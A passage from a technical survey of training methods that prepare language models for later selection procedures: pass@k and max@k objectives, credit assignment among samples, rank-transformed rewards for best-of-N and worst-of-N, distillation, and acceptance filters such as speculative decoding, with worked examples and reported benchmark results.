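Training for a selector that ranks answers by a learned score is harder. A small change in the scores usually leaves the winner as it was and occasionally replaces it outright, so "pick the best" has no useful slope for training to follow. Chow and colleagues get around this by approximating the distribution of the winner with a smooth formula:

π_BoN(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(λ_N · Q(x, y))

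Q is the win rate of answer y, the share of the model's own answers that score no higher than y. The constant λ_N grows with N. The exact best-of-N formula given earlier has (N − 1) · log Q in place of λ_N · Q. The two formulas nearly agree for the best answers, which matter most, because log Q is close to Q − 1 when Q is close to 1.

In the supervised version, the developer has example answers from an expert and maximises the log-probability that best-of-N would return them:

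log π(y|x) + λ_N · Q(x, y) − log Z(x)

The first term is ordinary imitation. The second is larger when the expert's answer would beat the model's other answers. Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The model can give other answers on most draws, as long as it gives the expert's answer often enough for that answer to appear among the N and win.

The reinforcement version draws N answers, has the selector pick one, and compares that winner's true reward with the average winner's. If the reward is above average, training makes the winner more likely and makes answers that the selector would have ranked above it less likely, since they would have displaced it. If the reward is below average, both changes reverse. The selector's score can therefore differ from the true reward. When both are the same pass-or-fail check, the expected update is the pass@k gradient with k = N.

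Chow and colleagues tested these methods on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using the MATH benchmark. Reinforcement training with the learned selector raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. A separate run that used the true reward for selection during training raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. The first run barely improved pass@32, and the second improved best-of-32 accuracy much less than the first did. Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, a version that learns only from correct answers raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%.

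Training with the learned selector also raised the accuracy of a single answer, from 22% to 26%. Selecting the best of 32 answers therefore added about five points both before and after training. Chow and colleagues suggest that sampling 32 answers at each step let the model explore more widely. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same learned selector as its reward did poorly, so the objective does seem to have mattered.

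### A modified reward for each output

When the reward is graded, such as the fraction of tests a program passes, the objective becomes max@k, the expected highest reward among k attempts. Walder and Karkhanis estimate it by drawing n outputs and averaging the best reward over every subset of size k. Sorting the outputs from worst to best avoids the slow step of listing all the subsets, because the output in position i is the best member of exactly C(i − 1, k − 1) of them.

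Training needs a separate reward for each output. An output's modified reward is the sum of the best original reward in each subset that contains it, divided by the total number of subsets. Any policy-gradient algorithm can use these modified rewards in place of the originals.

Suppose four programs pass 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of their tests, and k = 2. The best rewards in the six possible pairs are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of max@2 is their average, 0.70. The worst program belongs to three pairs, whose best rewards are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Its modified reward is their sum divided by six, or 0.30. The table shows this reward for each program, along with two refinements and the signal that ordinary training would use.

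| Tests passed | Ordinary training, centred | Max@2, unadjusted | Max@2, marginal contribution | Max@2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 30% | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| 60% | +0.04 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 90% | +0.14 | 0.45 | 0.28 | +0.20 |

### The credit problem

The unadjusted reward gives the worst program two-thirds as much credit as the best one, only because they share a pair. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this hitchhiking in *RSPO*. It does no harm on average, because better outputs still get more credit than worse ones, and raising every output equally changes nothing when probabilities must sum to one. But each update uses only a few samples and raises the probability of any poor outputs among them. These errors cancel only over many updates, which makes learning slow and noisy.

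The simplest way to train for max@k is to draw k answers and give each one the best score in the group. With k = 8, seven wrong answers can therefore receive full credit because of one correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues used this method in the RSPO experiments to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math on competition problems, results on five mathematics benchmarks got worse as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8.

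One remedy is to reward an output only for its marginal contribution, the amount by which it raises the best score of the subsets it joins. Zhang et al. and Walder and Karkhanis arrived at this independently. In the example, the worst program never raises the best score of a pair, so it gets no reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, a wrong answer gets zero, and a correct one gets credit only from subsets in which every other answer is wrong.

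A marginal contribution is never negative, so training can't directly discourage a bad output. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by taking the average best score of the subsets that contain an output and subtracting the average for those that don't. In the example, pairs with the best program average 0.9 and pairs without it average 0.5. Multiplying the difference of 0.4 by k/n, to match the units of the other columns, gives 0.20. These centred rewards always sum to zero. Both max@2 refinements leave the expected update unchanged and differ only in how noisy each update is.

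Centring the rewards by subtracting the average contribution of the other outputs would bias the gradient, because the output in question competes with the others and so affects their contributions.

Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with k = 2 and tested them with up to 256 attempts. Centring improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks over the marginal-contribution method, by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. In the Llama model, an approximate measure of gradient variance was 77% lower by the end of training. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts.

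An earlier comparison on programming problems also favours centring. Bagirov and colleagues also trained their coding model with several max@k estimators and measured max@128. (MBPP is a set of basic Python problems.)

| Training | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.598 | 0.619 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.647 | 0.530 | 0.484 |
| Centred and divided by standard deviation | 0.693 | 0.579 | 0.673 |
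| Corrected for reused samples | 0.718 | 0.616 | 0.710 |

The marginal-contribution method left the model worse than it was before training on all three benchmarks. Scale rather than centring may be partly responsible, because all the methods used the same learning rate but only some divided by the standard deviation.

The last row adds a correction that Bagirov and colleagues derived. Developers usually make several updates from one batch of samples, and after the first update the samples come from a slightly outdated model. The standard correction multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For max@k, each subset needs the product of k such ratios, and computing this for every subset takes too long. Since the ratios stay close to 1, Bagirov and colleagues replace the product with 1 plus the sum of the deviations from 1. The corrected method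 was significantly better than the runner-up on four of five benchmarks, but on CodeContests it improved on the untrained model by only 0.008.

### When k in use differs from k in training

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B on MATH with different values of k, drawing 16 answers per prompt each time. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, with standard errors of 0.5 to 0.8 points.

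| k in training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |

For one, two, four and eight attempts, the best model is the one trained for that number. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern. Training for too few attempts lowers the score more than training for too many. A model trained for eight attempts but used for one scores 1.5 points below the best model, while a model trained for one attempt but used for eight scores 5.5 points below. Training with k = 4 is a good compromise if the developer doesn't know how many attempts users will make, because the resulting model scores within 1.5 points of the best in every column.

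The drop in pass@1 can be larger in other settings. On HumanEval, raising k from 1 to 8 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's pass@1 from 67.4% to 63.6% and raised its pass@16 from 72.8% to 79.3%.

If the developer knows how the number of attempts will vary, the right objective is the average of pass@k over the values of k in use. This averages the prompt weights too, so training no longer neglects the easier prompts. If half of all requests get one attempt and half get eight, a prompt with a 50% success rate has a weight of 0.53, instead of 0.06 under pass@8 alone, and a prompt with a 5% success rate has a weight of 3.3.

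The number of samples per prompt, n, also limits the choice of k. If k equals n, the estimate is very noisy because there is only one subset of k samples. Walder and Karkhanis found that training Gemma2-9B with k = n = 16 gave a pass@16 of 44.8%, lower than the 48.4% from k = 8, even though k = 16 matched the test metric. Zhang and colleagues varied n with k fixed at 4 and found that n = 4 was worst and n = 32 best. They recommend drawing at least 2k samples.

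### Why training for pass@k can lower pass@1

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fall in pass@1 arises from conflicts between prompts. For any one prompt, the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by a non-negative number, so a small step that improves one metric can't worsen the other. But all prompts share the same parameters, so a change that helps with some can hurt with others, and pass@k training gives hard prompts far more weight in the update.

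Suppose 80% of prompts are easy, and a model solves each of them half the time. The other 20% are hard, and it solves each of them only 5% of the time. Suppose also that training can either raise the success rate on every easy prompt by one percentage point and lower it on every hard prompt by one point, or do the reverse.

Turning the dial towards the easy prompts changes average pass@1 by 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 points. For pass@8, we multiply each change by its prompt's weight, which gives 0.8 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 5.6, or about −1.1 points. Training for pass@8 therefore turns the dial towards the hard prompts, and lowers pass@1 by 0.6 points for every 1.1 points it adds to pass@8. In this example, the easy prompts still outweigh the hard ones at k = 3, so the conflict begins at k = 4.

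For the general condition, let a(x) be the agreement score of prompt x, which is the inner product of that prompt's pass@1 gradient with the average pass@1 gradient over all prompts. A positive score means that improving this prompt also tends to improve average pass@1. Let w(x) be the prompt's pass@k weight. The inner product of the two average gradients is then

⟨∇pass@k, ∇pass@1⟩ = E[w(x) · a(x)]

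A small step along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1 exactly when this weighted average is negative. The unweighted average of the agreement scores a(x) is the squared length of the pass@1 gradient, which can't be negative. So the objectives conflict only if some prompts have negative agreement scores and pass@k gives those prompts enough extra weight. If the hard prompts have positive agreement scores, even a very large k doesn't lower pass@1. The result applies to one small step and doesn't by itself predict the outcome of a whole training run.

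Barakat and colleagues first looked for this pattern in two existing reasoning models. They sampled 2,000 MATH problems and compared the very hard ones with the very easy ones for each model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had success rates below 10% on 86 problems and above 85% on 464. The hard problems tended to have negative agreement scores and the easy ones positive scores. The average score was positive without weights and negative with them. The same reversal occurred in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had only 29 hard problems and 627 easy ones. However, leaving out all medium-difficulty problems makes a reversal more likely, and the gradients covered only the final hidden layer.

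Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for pass@8 in five independent runs and tested it on 500 held-out problems. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
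| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Over the full run, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 points. The fall is measured against the model before training, so pass@8 training made single attempts worse, in addition to missing any gain that ordinary training might have brought. Stopping at step 250 would have kept almost three-quarters of the pass@8 gain with a little over a third of the pass@1 loss.

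Pass@1 still matters in a system that usually makes several attempts, because answers to some prompts can't be checked reliably and some users can't wait for several answers. Walder and Karkhanis limited the drop in pass@1 by lowering k during training. They used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps, so that the model would explore, and k = 1 after that. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it at every larger number of attempts they tested.

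Another option is to mix the pass@k training signal with the ordinary one, because pass@k training can lose the signal from a prompt. With 16 samples and k = 8, once 10 answers are correct, every group of eight contains a correct one and the prompt's estimated weight falls to zero. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe a method by Chen and co-workers that adds back some of the ordinary signal, in a proportion that depends on how often the model solves the prompt. Barakat and colleagues suggest limiting the weights of hard prompts, or measuring agreement scores before choosing k, but they did not test either.

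### Hard problems

Training for several attempts sometimes improves single-attempt accuracy too. Walder and Karkhanis also trained Gemma2-9B on the easier puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual reasoning that was difficult for a model of its size. Ordinary training stalled, reaching a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@16 of 8% on held-out puzzles. Training with k = 8 reached 27% and 45%. During training, the ordinary model solved 12% of the puzzles at least once, while the k = 8 model solved 84%. Emphasizing rare successes seems to have helped the model learn from puzzles that ordinary training almost never solved.

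*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on even harder mathematics problems, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Raising k lowered both pass@1 and the share of these problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

Their main explanation, which follows from the gradient formula, is that multiplying ∇p by eight still gives the model nothing to learn from if p is zero. They add that pass@k training gives some reward to wrong answers, which narrows the gap between a rare success and the failures around it. The size of this effect depends on the estimator. If one answer in 16 is correct and k = 8, the unadjusted method gives each wrong answer 47% of the correct answer's reward. With centred rewards, the correct answer stands out from the wrong ones exactly as much as in ordinary training.

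Qu and colleagues also tried adding easier problems to the training set, hoping that skills learned on them would transfer, but progress on the hard problems levelled off sooner than it did without the easier ones. They succeeded by showing the model the opening of a human-written solution during part of its training, which produced some correct answers to learn from. The model then got better at solving the same problems without the help. A developer can therefore check whether pass@k training is worth trying by first sampling each prompt many times. If the model never succeeds on a prompt, the developer has to find another source of correct answers before the choice of k can matter.

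## Reshaping the reward to suit a known selection procedure

Training for the best of several attempts works well when a check can tell right answers from wrong ones. Many requests have no such check, so developers compare answers instead, for example by asking which of two summaries a reader would prefer. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general treatment of this case. It keeps the usual training algorithm and changes only the reward, so that the trained model suits whatever procedure will later pick from its outputs.

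### Selection as a map between distributions

A selection procedure T turns the distribution π of a model's raw outputs into the distribution T[π] of outputs that users receive. With no selection, T[π] = π.

To measure success, draw one answer from T[π] and one from T[π₀], where π₀ is the reference model, and see which has the higher reward. Both models get the same selector. The win rate W(π) is the chance that the new policy's answer wins, with a tie counting as half. The objective is

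maximise over π: W(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL penalty applies to the policy itself, before selection. Chow and colleagues also score what remains after selection, but they use expected reward instead of a win rate and don't penalize divergence from the reference.

### Why reward and policy determine each other

Balashankar and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective also solves the ordinary training problem, with a transformed reward R in place of the original one. If T is smooth enough to differentiate, the two satisfy a pair of equations:

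π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

R(x, y) = ∂W/∂π(y|x), evaluated at π = π\*

Such a reward exists because setting R = β · log(π\*/π₀) makes any chosen policy π\* optimal. The second equation is more informative because it sets an answer's reward to the rate at which the win rate would rise if the policy gave that answer slightly more probability.

Without selection, this rate is the answer's rank, u, which is the share of the reference model's answers that it beats. When there is selection, the rate also depends on the policy's other answers, because a good answer adds little if the other draws usually include a better one. The designer therefore can't work out the reward without knowing the policy, which itself depends on the reward.

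Alternating between the two equations until they converge is impractical for a language model, because computing the reward of a single answer requires a sum over all possible outputs. It is also unclear whether this would reach the best policy.

### Rank, transform, train

The problem becomes much simpler if the procedure uses only the ranking of answers, as best-of-N does. If no two answers tie, the ranks of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any model and reward. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the win rate and the KL divergence then depend only on the procedure, the transformation and β. A designer can therefore search for a good transformation on a toy model whose "answers" are random numbers between 0 and 1, then apply it to a real model.

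For best-of-N, the pair of equations reduces to a curve Φ(u) that converts rank into reward. Its slope is

Φ′(u) = N² · u^(N−1) · F(u)^(N−1)

where F(u) is the share of the policy's answers that rank below u. Raising an answer past rank u changes the result only if the reference's best answer is close to u and the policy's other N − 1 answers are all below it. The two powers in the formula reflect these two conditions. With N = 1 the slope is constant, and the reward is simply the rank. With N = 4 and a policy that still matches the reference, the slope is 16u⁶, so a small improvement at rank 0.9 is worth 34 times as much as the same improvement at the median. As the policy gets better, F(u) falls in the middle ranks and the curve bends more sharply.

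On the toy model, Balashankar and colleagues found that a simple exponential, e^(tu), does almost as well as the exact curve, with t = 5 for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4. Their practical method has three steps:

1. Draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the reference model and score them.
2. During training, replace each new answer's reward with the share of those 100 that it beats, and apply the exponential.
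3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the result.

Ranking took about 29% of total training time. It removes differences in scale between prompts. When the team compared scores with ranks for ten prompts, the relationship varied from prompt to prompt, so the same raw score could mean an excellent answer to one question and a mediocre answer to another. But ranking discards information, since an answer that narrowly beats the rest gets the same rank as one that beats them by a wide margin.

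Rank rewards also make it possible to predict which answers training will favour. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that the normalising constant Z, which normally differs between prompts and is very hard to estimate, becomes β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. Training that reaches the exact optimum raises the probability of an answer only if its rank exceeds β · log Z. Only the top 23% of the reference model's answers pass this threshold at β = 0.1, and only the top 5% at β = 0.01.

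### The upper tail and the lower tail

Worst-of-N returns the lowest-scoring of N answers. It models a user who retries until something bad appears, so it measures how bad the worst of several answers is likely to be. Its output has density N · π(y|x) · (1 − u)^(N−1), where u is now the answer's rank among the policy's own outputs. The slope of the ideal reward curve is the mirror image of the one for best-of-N:

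Φ′(u) = N² · (1 − u)^(N−1) · (1 − F(u))^(N−1)

This slope is steepest at the bottom, because improving an already good answer does not improve the worst answer in the group. A suitable exponential for N = 4 is −e^(−10u), which penalises low-ranking answers heavily and barely distinguishes among the rest.

Suppose the reference model gives five answers to a prompt, each with probability 20%. Their raw rewards are 1.2, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 4.6. An answer's tie with itself counts as half, so the ranks are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the probabilities after exact training on three versions of the reward, with β chosen so that each policy is 0.22 nats from the reference.

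| Rank u | Reference | Trained on u | Trained on e^(10u) | Trained on −e^(−10u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 6% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 16% | 12% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 26% | 14% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 43% | 49% | 28% |

Training on the untransformed rank shifts probability steadily towards better answers. The convex transformation, e^(10u), concentrates on the best answer and leaves the others nearly equal, while −e^(−10u) almost eliminates the worst. Each policy wins most often against the reference under the procedure it was meant for:

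| Reward used in training | One answer | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 68.1% | 65.7% | 75.1% |
| e^(10u) | 65.4% | 67.3% | 63.2% |
| −e^(−10u) | 63.4% | 58.3% | 81.7% |

The convex transformation gains only 1.6 points on best-of-4, partly because best-of-4 sampling from the reference already returns the top answer 59% of the time. Choosing the wrong transformation can lose much more than this. A model trained for best-of-4 does 18.5 points worse on worst-of-4 than one trained for worst-of-4.

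### Training a model to do without the selector

Best-of-N distillation instead trains a model to imitate the selector's choices, usually to avoid having to run the selector. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a voice system that can't use best-of-N directly because the selector needs complete candidates, and the system has to start speaking before they are ready.

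As noted earlier, best-of-N is equivalent to exact training on the logarithm of rank. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that this reward mainly discourages bad answers. Moving an answer from rank 0.05 to 0.1 is worth as much as moving one from 0.5 to 1. That makes sense when every answer goes to a user. If a selector will discard the bad answers, the reward should instead increase fastest near the top ranks.

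Suppose a distilled model imitates best-of-4 exactly, which puts it 0.64 nats from the reference model. A second model moves the same distance by raising only the probability of the top tenth of answers, from 10% to 55%. When each model gives a single answer, the distilled model beats the reference 80% of the time and the second model beats it 73% of the time. If the developer then applies best-of-4 to all three models, the distilled model still beats the reference 80% of the time, but the second model now beats it 86% of the time.

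Sessa and colleagues train towards the best-of-N distribution with a mixture of two KL divergences. Minimising one amounts to imitating selected answers and tends to cover all of them, while minimising the other amounts to reinforcement learning on log rank and tends to concentrate on a few. In a summarisation test with N = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences, whereas imitation alone produced lower-ranked answers.

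Dai and Du note that a single round of distillation can at most match the original model's best-of-N. But taking the best of N outputs from a model that already matches best-of-N is equivalent to taking the best of N² from the original. Sessa and colleagues therefore repeat the process with N = 2, each time distilling from a slowly updated copy of the model. At each step, the model imitates the better of two answers from this copy. It also generates its own answer and is penalized by log 16 if that answer is worse than both. A median answer is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its expected penalty is log 2, the same as under the log-rank reward. This method improved reward more per nat of divergence than standard reinforcement learning did, and Google used it to train its Gemma 1.1 models.

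Distillation has worked less well in robot control. *FASTER* (2026) reports that a policy trained to imitate the selected actions performed substantially worse than a method that kept selection, and attributes this to the scoring function, which was still being trained and so kept changing the target. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) replaced best-of-N with a one-step controller trained directly to raise the value score. On one task the controller eventually matched best-of-N's 96% success rate, but on another, where best-of-N reached 91%, no setting worked. A controller trained this way is not limited, as best-of-N is, to actions generated by a model of past behaviour. These results are weak evidence about language models, because their reward model usually stays fixed during training.

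### Results on dialogue and summaries

Balashankar and colleagues tested their method on two dialogue datasets from Anthropic, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained PaLM-2 S, a Google model now several generations old, with a reward model of the same size. The baselines were ordinary reinforcement learning on the raw reward, two best-of-N distillation methods (BOND and BonBon), and IPO, a preference-learning method whose ideal solution is the same as that of training on untransformed rank. They varied β from 0.01 to 0.09 and compared win rates at similar distances from the reference.

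| Task | Procedure | Largest gain over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Best of 4 | 3% |
| Summaries | Best of 4 | 8% |
| Harmless dialogue | Worst of 4 | 5% |

The table shows the largest gaps, not averages. With no selection, the same method with untransformed ranks also did better than the baselines on both dialogue tasks and about as well on summaries. Ranking therefore helps somewhat on its own, and the gains in the table come from both ranking and transformation.

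Like the team's method, GRPO scores answers relative to their group, but it ignores later selection. The team compared their method with a simplified version of GRPO that scored about the same number of answers. The two performed similarly on single answers, but the team's method did better on best-of-4, which suggests that the transformation did contribute.

The judge was a larger model, PaLM-2 M, trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model. It agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, roughly as often as human raters agree with each other. But because the two models shared training data, they may also share mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake would appear to improve. The gains need confirmation from people or from a judge trained on different data.

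### How far the assumptions hold

The method assumes that the developer knows the selection procedure in advance. A moderate error in N seems to do little harm. On helpfulness, e^(5u) was the better transformation for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4, but both beat the baselines at N = 2, 4 and 32. The method also beat the baselines when the procedure redrew until an answer reached the reference's 85th percentile, up to 32 draws. Confusing best-of-N with worst-of-N would do much more harm, as the five-answer example shows. If a system faces both in known proportions, the theorem suggests that the developer can average the two ideal reward curves, computing both for the same policy, because the derivative of an average win rate is the average of the derivatives.

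A developer may also want to change N after training. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates from logged data how well different values of N would perform. Because a larger N can amplify the score's errors, one of the paper's rules picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over the reference. If the best N differs greatly from the one used in training, the developer should reconsider the transformation too.

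The reward must also order answers correctly. Converting rewards to ranks can fix their scale but not their order, and a convex transformation gives most of the weight to the highest-ranked answers, including those that the reward model overrates. Balashankar and colleagues planted a misleading phrase in their preference data and found that calibrated reward models relied on it less than uncalibrated ones. Exact ranking never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt, so this benefit must have come from some other difference in how they built the calibrated models.

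The ranks are estimates even when the reward is perfect. With 100 reference answers, there is at least a 95% chance that every estimated rank for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true one. An error of 0.14 would change e^(10u) by a factor of four. Errors near the top are usually much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 at rank 0.95, which changes e^(10u) by roughly a quarter. But any answer that beats all 100 gets the maximum rank, so the method can't reliably tell a one-in-a-hundred answer from a one-in-a-thousand answer.

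The transformation matters less when the KL penalty is weak. Matrenok and colleagues prove that as β approaches zero, all smooth, strictly increasing transformations with a finite value and a non-zero slope at rank 1 lead to the same policy, once β is rescaled to match their slopes. This is because the policy then produces only answers ranked very close to the top, where each transformation is almost linear. The choice may still matter in real training, since log rank did slightly worse than plain rank in their preliminary experiments, even though the theory predicts no difference at small β.

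Finally, the objective penalises divergence before selection instead of after it. Balashankar and colleagues argue that a model prepared for one procedure must still be useful for tasks that don't use that procedure. They also note that a penalty after selection would reduce the problem to the standard one, because the designer could find the best distribution of selected answers and then work backwards to the policy that produces it.

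To support the penalty, they offer a proof that, for a simple class of models called log-linear models, training with the penalty is equivalent to optimising the reward and the original fine-tuning task together. However, the identity they use holds for KL(π₀ ‖ π), not for the KL(π ‖ π₀) in their objective, so the proof supports a closely related penalty rather than the one they use.

A penalty computed before selection also understates how far the delivered answers move from the reference. The model that raised the top tenth of answers is 0.64 nats from the reference when it answers once. After best-of-4, the answers users receive are 2.25 nats from the reference's single answers. A developer who uses the penalty because the reward model is unreliable far from the reference should therefore measure the divergence again after selection.

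## Training for a filter that accepts or rejects

Unlike best-of-N, which always returns an answer however poor the candidates are, a filter can reject everything and leave the user with nothing. The training objective therefore needs a penalty for rejection as well as a value for the outputs that pass.

### The cost of a rejection

Let a(y) be the probability that the filter accepts output y, v(y) the value of y to a user who sees it, and c the cost of a rejection. The objective is

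maximise over π: J(π) = E[a(y) · v(y) − (1 − a(y)) · c]

where y is a single output drawn from π. An accepted output earns v and a rejected one earns −c. Adding c to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so we can also say that a rejected output earns nothing and an accepted one earns v + c. When c is large, passing the filter matters much more than differences in quality among the outputs that pass.

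If a designer drops c and maximises the average quality of accepted outputs, V = E[a · v]/P, where P is the pass rate, rejections do not lower the score. A policy that passes the filter once in a million attempts, with a perfect answer, would get a perfect score. Research on selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer, often measures performance this way. *UtilityBench* (2026) points out that such measures count only accepted predictions, so a rejected input has no value of its own.

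The gradient of V shows how training could drift in that direction. It gives each sample the weight

a(y) · (v(y) − V) / P

Rejected outputs have zero weight, so training never discourages them directly, but it does discourage accepted outputs that are worse than the accepted average, even useful ones. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Pass rate | Quality when accepted | J at c = 0 | J at c = 0.12 | J at c = 0.4 |
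|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 60% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Cautious | 90% | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Nearly always rejected | 1% | 1.00 | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.39 |

The ambitious policy is better when the penalty for a rejection is below 0.12, and the cautious one is better above that. Ranking the policies by the quality of their accepted outputs would put the third policy first, even though it is useless.

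If the system redraws after each rejection, the user eventually gets an answer, and the main drawback is the extra computing time. A policy needs on average (1 − P)/P rejected draws before one passes, so with a penalty of d per rejected draw it is worth V − d(1 − P)/P. Maximising V alone is therefore right only if d is zero. The ambitious policy is worth more than the cautious one until d reaches about 0.61.

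*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two alternatives for developers who can't quantify how bad a rejection is. They can fix the share of cases the model must answer and minimise errors, or fix the error rate and answer as many cases as possible.

### When the acceptance rule is known exactly

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study a system that redraws until an output passes an exact check. Their ideal is g, the original model's distribution restricted to outputs that pass. Sampling from the original model and filtering gives exactly g, but may take a very long time. They therefore train a new model π to approximate g, and prove that

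KL(g ‖ π) = KL(g ‖ π_acc) − log P

where π_acc is the distribution of π's accepted outputs. The first term on the right measures how far those outputs are from the ideal, and the second grows as the pass rate falls. Reducing the left-hand side limits both problems at once.

In one test, Gemma-2B had to write 30 tokens of text containing the word "amazing". The original model passed once in 435 draws (0.23%). Training raised this to once in 2.4 draws (41.6%) and kept the accepted texts close to g. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised the pass rate, but the word then appeared mostly near the start and the texts were less varied.

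The filter is still necessary after training because fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so a forbidden output remains possible. Kim and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory (P ≠ NP), that for some checks no efficient model that writes token by token can match g exactly.

Speculative decoding, a method for making large models faster, also has an exact acceptance rule. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the target gives it p, the target accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, the target supplies a replacement token and discards the rest of the draft. This procedure preserves the target's output distribution, so rejections only slow generation.

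The average chance that a token passes is the overlap between the draft model's distribution and the target's, Σ min(p, q). If the target gives two tokens 50% each and the draft model gives them 80% and 20%, the overlap is 70%. Developers usually train draft models to minimise KL divergence from the target, which would also maximise overlap if the draft model could copy the target perfectly. But a draft model typically has only 1–5% as many parameters as the target, so it can't. *LK Losses* (Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Minimising KL divergence gives an overlap of 50%, while maximising overlap directly gives 60%.

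Training on overlap alone worked badly for draft models that started from random weights, because the gradient of the overlap is tiny when the draft and target distributions are far apart. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, one such model produced 2.67 tokens per round, compared with 3.39 after KL training. Samarin and colleagues therefore start mainly with KL divergence and shift towards overlap as the pass rate rises. With ordinary sampling, this increased the average number of tokens per round by 3.5% to 8.2% across six target models.

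Early tokens matter more than late ones, because a rejection discards everything after it. If the tokens in a draft pass with probabilities α₁, α₂ and so on, the expected number accepted is

α₁ + α₁α₂ + α₁α₂α₃ + …

With three tokens at 0.8 each, this comes to 1.95. Raising the first probability to 0.9 adds 0.24, while raising the third adds only 0.06.

*Directly Maximizing On-policy Expected Accepted Length for Speculative Decoding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FReDraft, a method that trains for this sum using drafts that the draft model itself generates. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, with the same draft architecture throughout and a target model that always picks its most likely token.

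| Training method | Accepted length, Qwen3-4B | Speed-up, Qwen3-4B | Accepted length, Qwen3-8B | Speed-up, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the target's text | 5.73 | 3.13× | 5.67 | 4.18× |
| LK loss | 6.01 | 3.34× | 6.03 | 4.52× |
| KL divergence on the model's own drafts | 6.23 | 3.45× | 6.34 | 4.75× |
| FReDraft | 6.94 | 3.79× | 7.08 | 5.09× |

The objective needed a good gradient estimate to work. A simple estimate from sampled tokens left 87.7% of them without a training signal, and the resulting model did worse than one trained by imitation. Zhang and colleagues fixed this mainly by calculating each position's pass probability from the two models' full distributions, which requires knowing the acceptance rule exactly.

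A model trained for one acceptance rule can do slightly worse under another. In *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model for the min(1, p/q) rule. Under that rule, its accepted length was 5.75, compared with 5.00 for KL training. Under a greedy rule, which accepts only the target model's most likely token, its accepted length was 4.43, compared with 4.49 for KL training. This loss is small and the output is still the target model's own, but with a content filter, a mismatch between the rule used in training and the one applied later can affect what users see.

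### False alarms and misses

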